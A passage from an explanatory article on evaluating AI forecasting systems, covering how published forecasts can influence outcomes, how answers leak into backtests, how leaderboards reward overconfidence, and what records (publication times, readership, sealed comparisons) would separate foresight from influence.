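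Using different companies' systems may not solve this problem. In a Metaculus survey of the Spring 2026 entrants, the ten highest-scoring developers who replied all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Many bots combine several models and do their own research, so their errors are not identical. But a regulator who checked one company's forecast against another's might still get much the same opinion from both.

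### Shared causes, leaked answers and bold bets

Paleka and colleagues explain that many forecasting questions depend on the same underlying event. For example, a presidential election affects questions about student loans, trade and foreign policy. If a widely read forecast changed the result of an election that 40 other questions depended on, that one influence could add 40 apparent successes to the forecaster's record.

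Organisers can reduce this double counting by giving related questions less weight. Under a method Metaculus proposed in 2024, each of three logically related questions counts as half a question. However, the organisers have to know which questions are related. Runs on two distant banks may be unrelated until depositors at both start reading the same AI's forecasts. The AI's influence then creates a correlation that the organisers had no reason to allow for when they set the weights.

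A system tested on past events cannot influence them, but the answers may leak. The model may have learned them in training, or a search engine may return pages updated since then. Sometimes the model can infer the answer from the question itself. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner. Live tests avoid leaks but let forecasts influence outcomes if people can read them. Sealed forecasts of future events avoid both problems, but the developer has to wait for the results.

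A model tested on past events can also copy an old public forecast that influenced those events. If a market price in 2024 helped to bring about an event, a model that copies the price will look accurate in a test in 2026. Copying can also create a loop when the model forecasts future events. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions while relying heavily on market prices. If traders consult that system, they may treat its answer as independent confirmation of a price that it mostly copied from them.

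Contestants can also gain from overconfidence when many questions share a cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next presidential election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster would allow for both results when predicting events in 2025. One who only wants to win the contest would do better to pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate were sure to win. That strategy fails badly half the time, but it has a much better chance of coming first.

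When many AI forecasters compete, the one at the top of the leaderboard is likely to be both lucky and overconfident. Newspapers and investors are also most likely to follow that system, so its next forecasts will tend to be extreme and reach a large audience. If readers react in ways that make those forecasts more likely to come true, the system's record can hide overconfidence that a test with sealed forecasts would expose.

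### What a readable record would contain

To separate foresight from influence, a reader needs to know when people first saw a forecast, who saw it, and what they did in response. The reader also needs sealed forecasts by the same system for comparison. Suppose a newspaper's AI gives a bank a 90% chance of a run, and the run happens. A useful record might show that:

- the newspaper published the forecast at 9 a.m. on Monday
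- 20,000 of the bank's depositors opened the article that morning
- withdrawals were normal until 9 a.m. and had tripled by noon
- when the AI gave similar banks a 90% chance in sealed forecasts, only 15% of them had a run.

A scorekeeper can use the time of publication to rule out influence, since withdrawals on Sunday could not have been a response to Monday's article. Details of who saw a forecast and what they did can also help, because a forecast can be treated much like a sealed one if nobody able to affect the event saw it or acted on it. The comparison with sealed forecasts is the most informative part of the record, especially if the system's operators choose at random which forecasts to withhold.

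Such a record is harder to keep when people consult an AI individually. De Neufville expects decision makers to ask AI systems detailed questions about what would make an event more or less likely. Thousands of depositors could ask about the same bank in private and get similar answers without anyone publishing a forecast. The company that runs the system could count those conversations but would usually not know what the users did next.

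Metaculus already has much of what it would need to run a sealed comparison on FutureEval, in which it would choose half of the questions at random and hide the bots' forecasts and comments on them until the outcomes are known. Spring 2026 had about 166 yes-or-no questions, so Metaculus would need nearly five seasons to reach the 770 required to detect a shift from 50% to 60%. The published methods of Metaculus and ForecastBench do not include tracking who reads the forecasts or what those readers do.

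Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, comes closer to a readable record of public AI forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts by three companies' systems, with each system's reasoning, beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It dates the forecasts, which range from 16 June for the company Mantic to 27 July for the last of FutureSearch's, and keeps resolved and cancelled questions visible so that failures do not disappear. It does not list who read the forecasts, any action those readers took, or any sealed forecasts for comparison.
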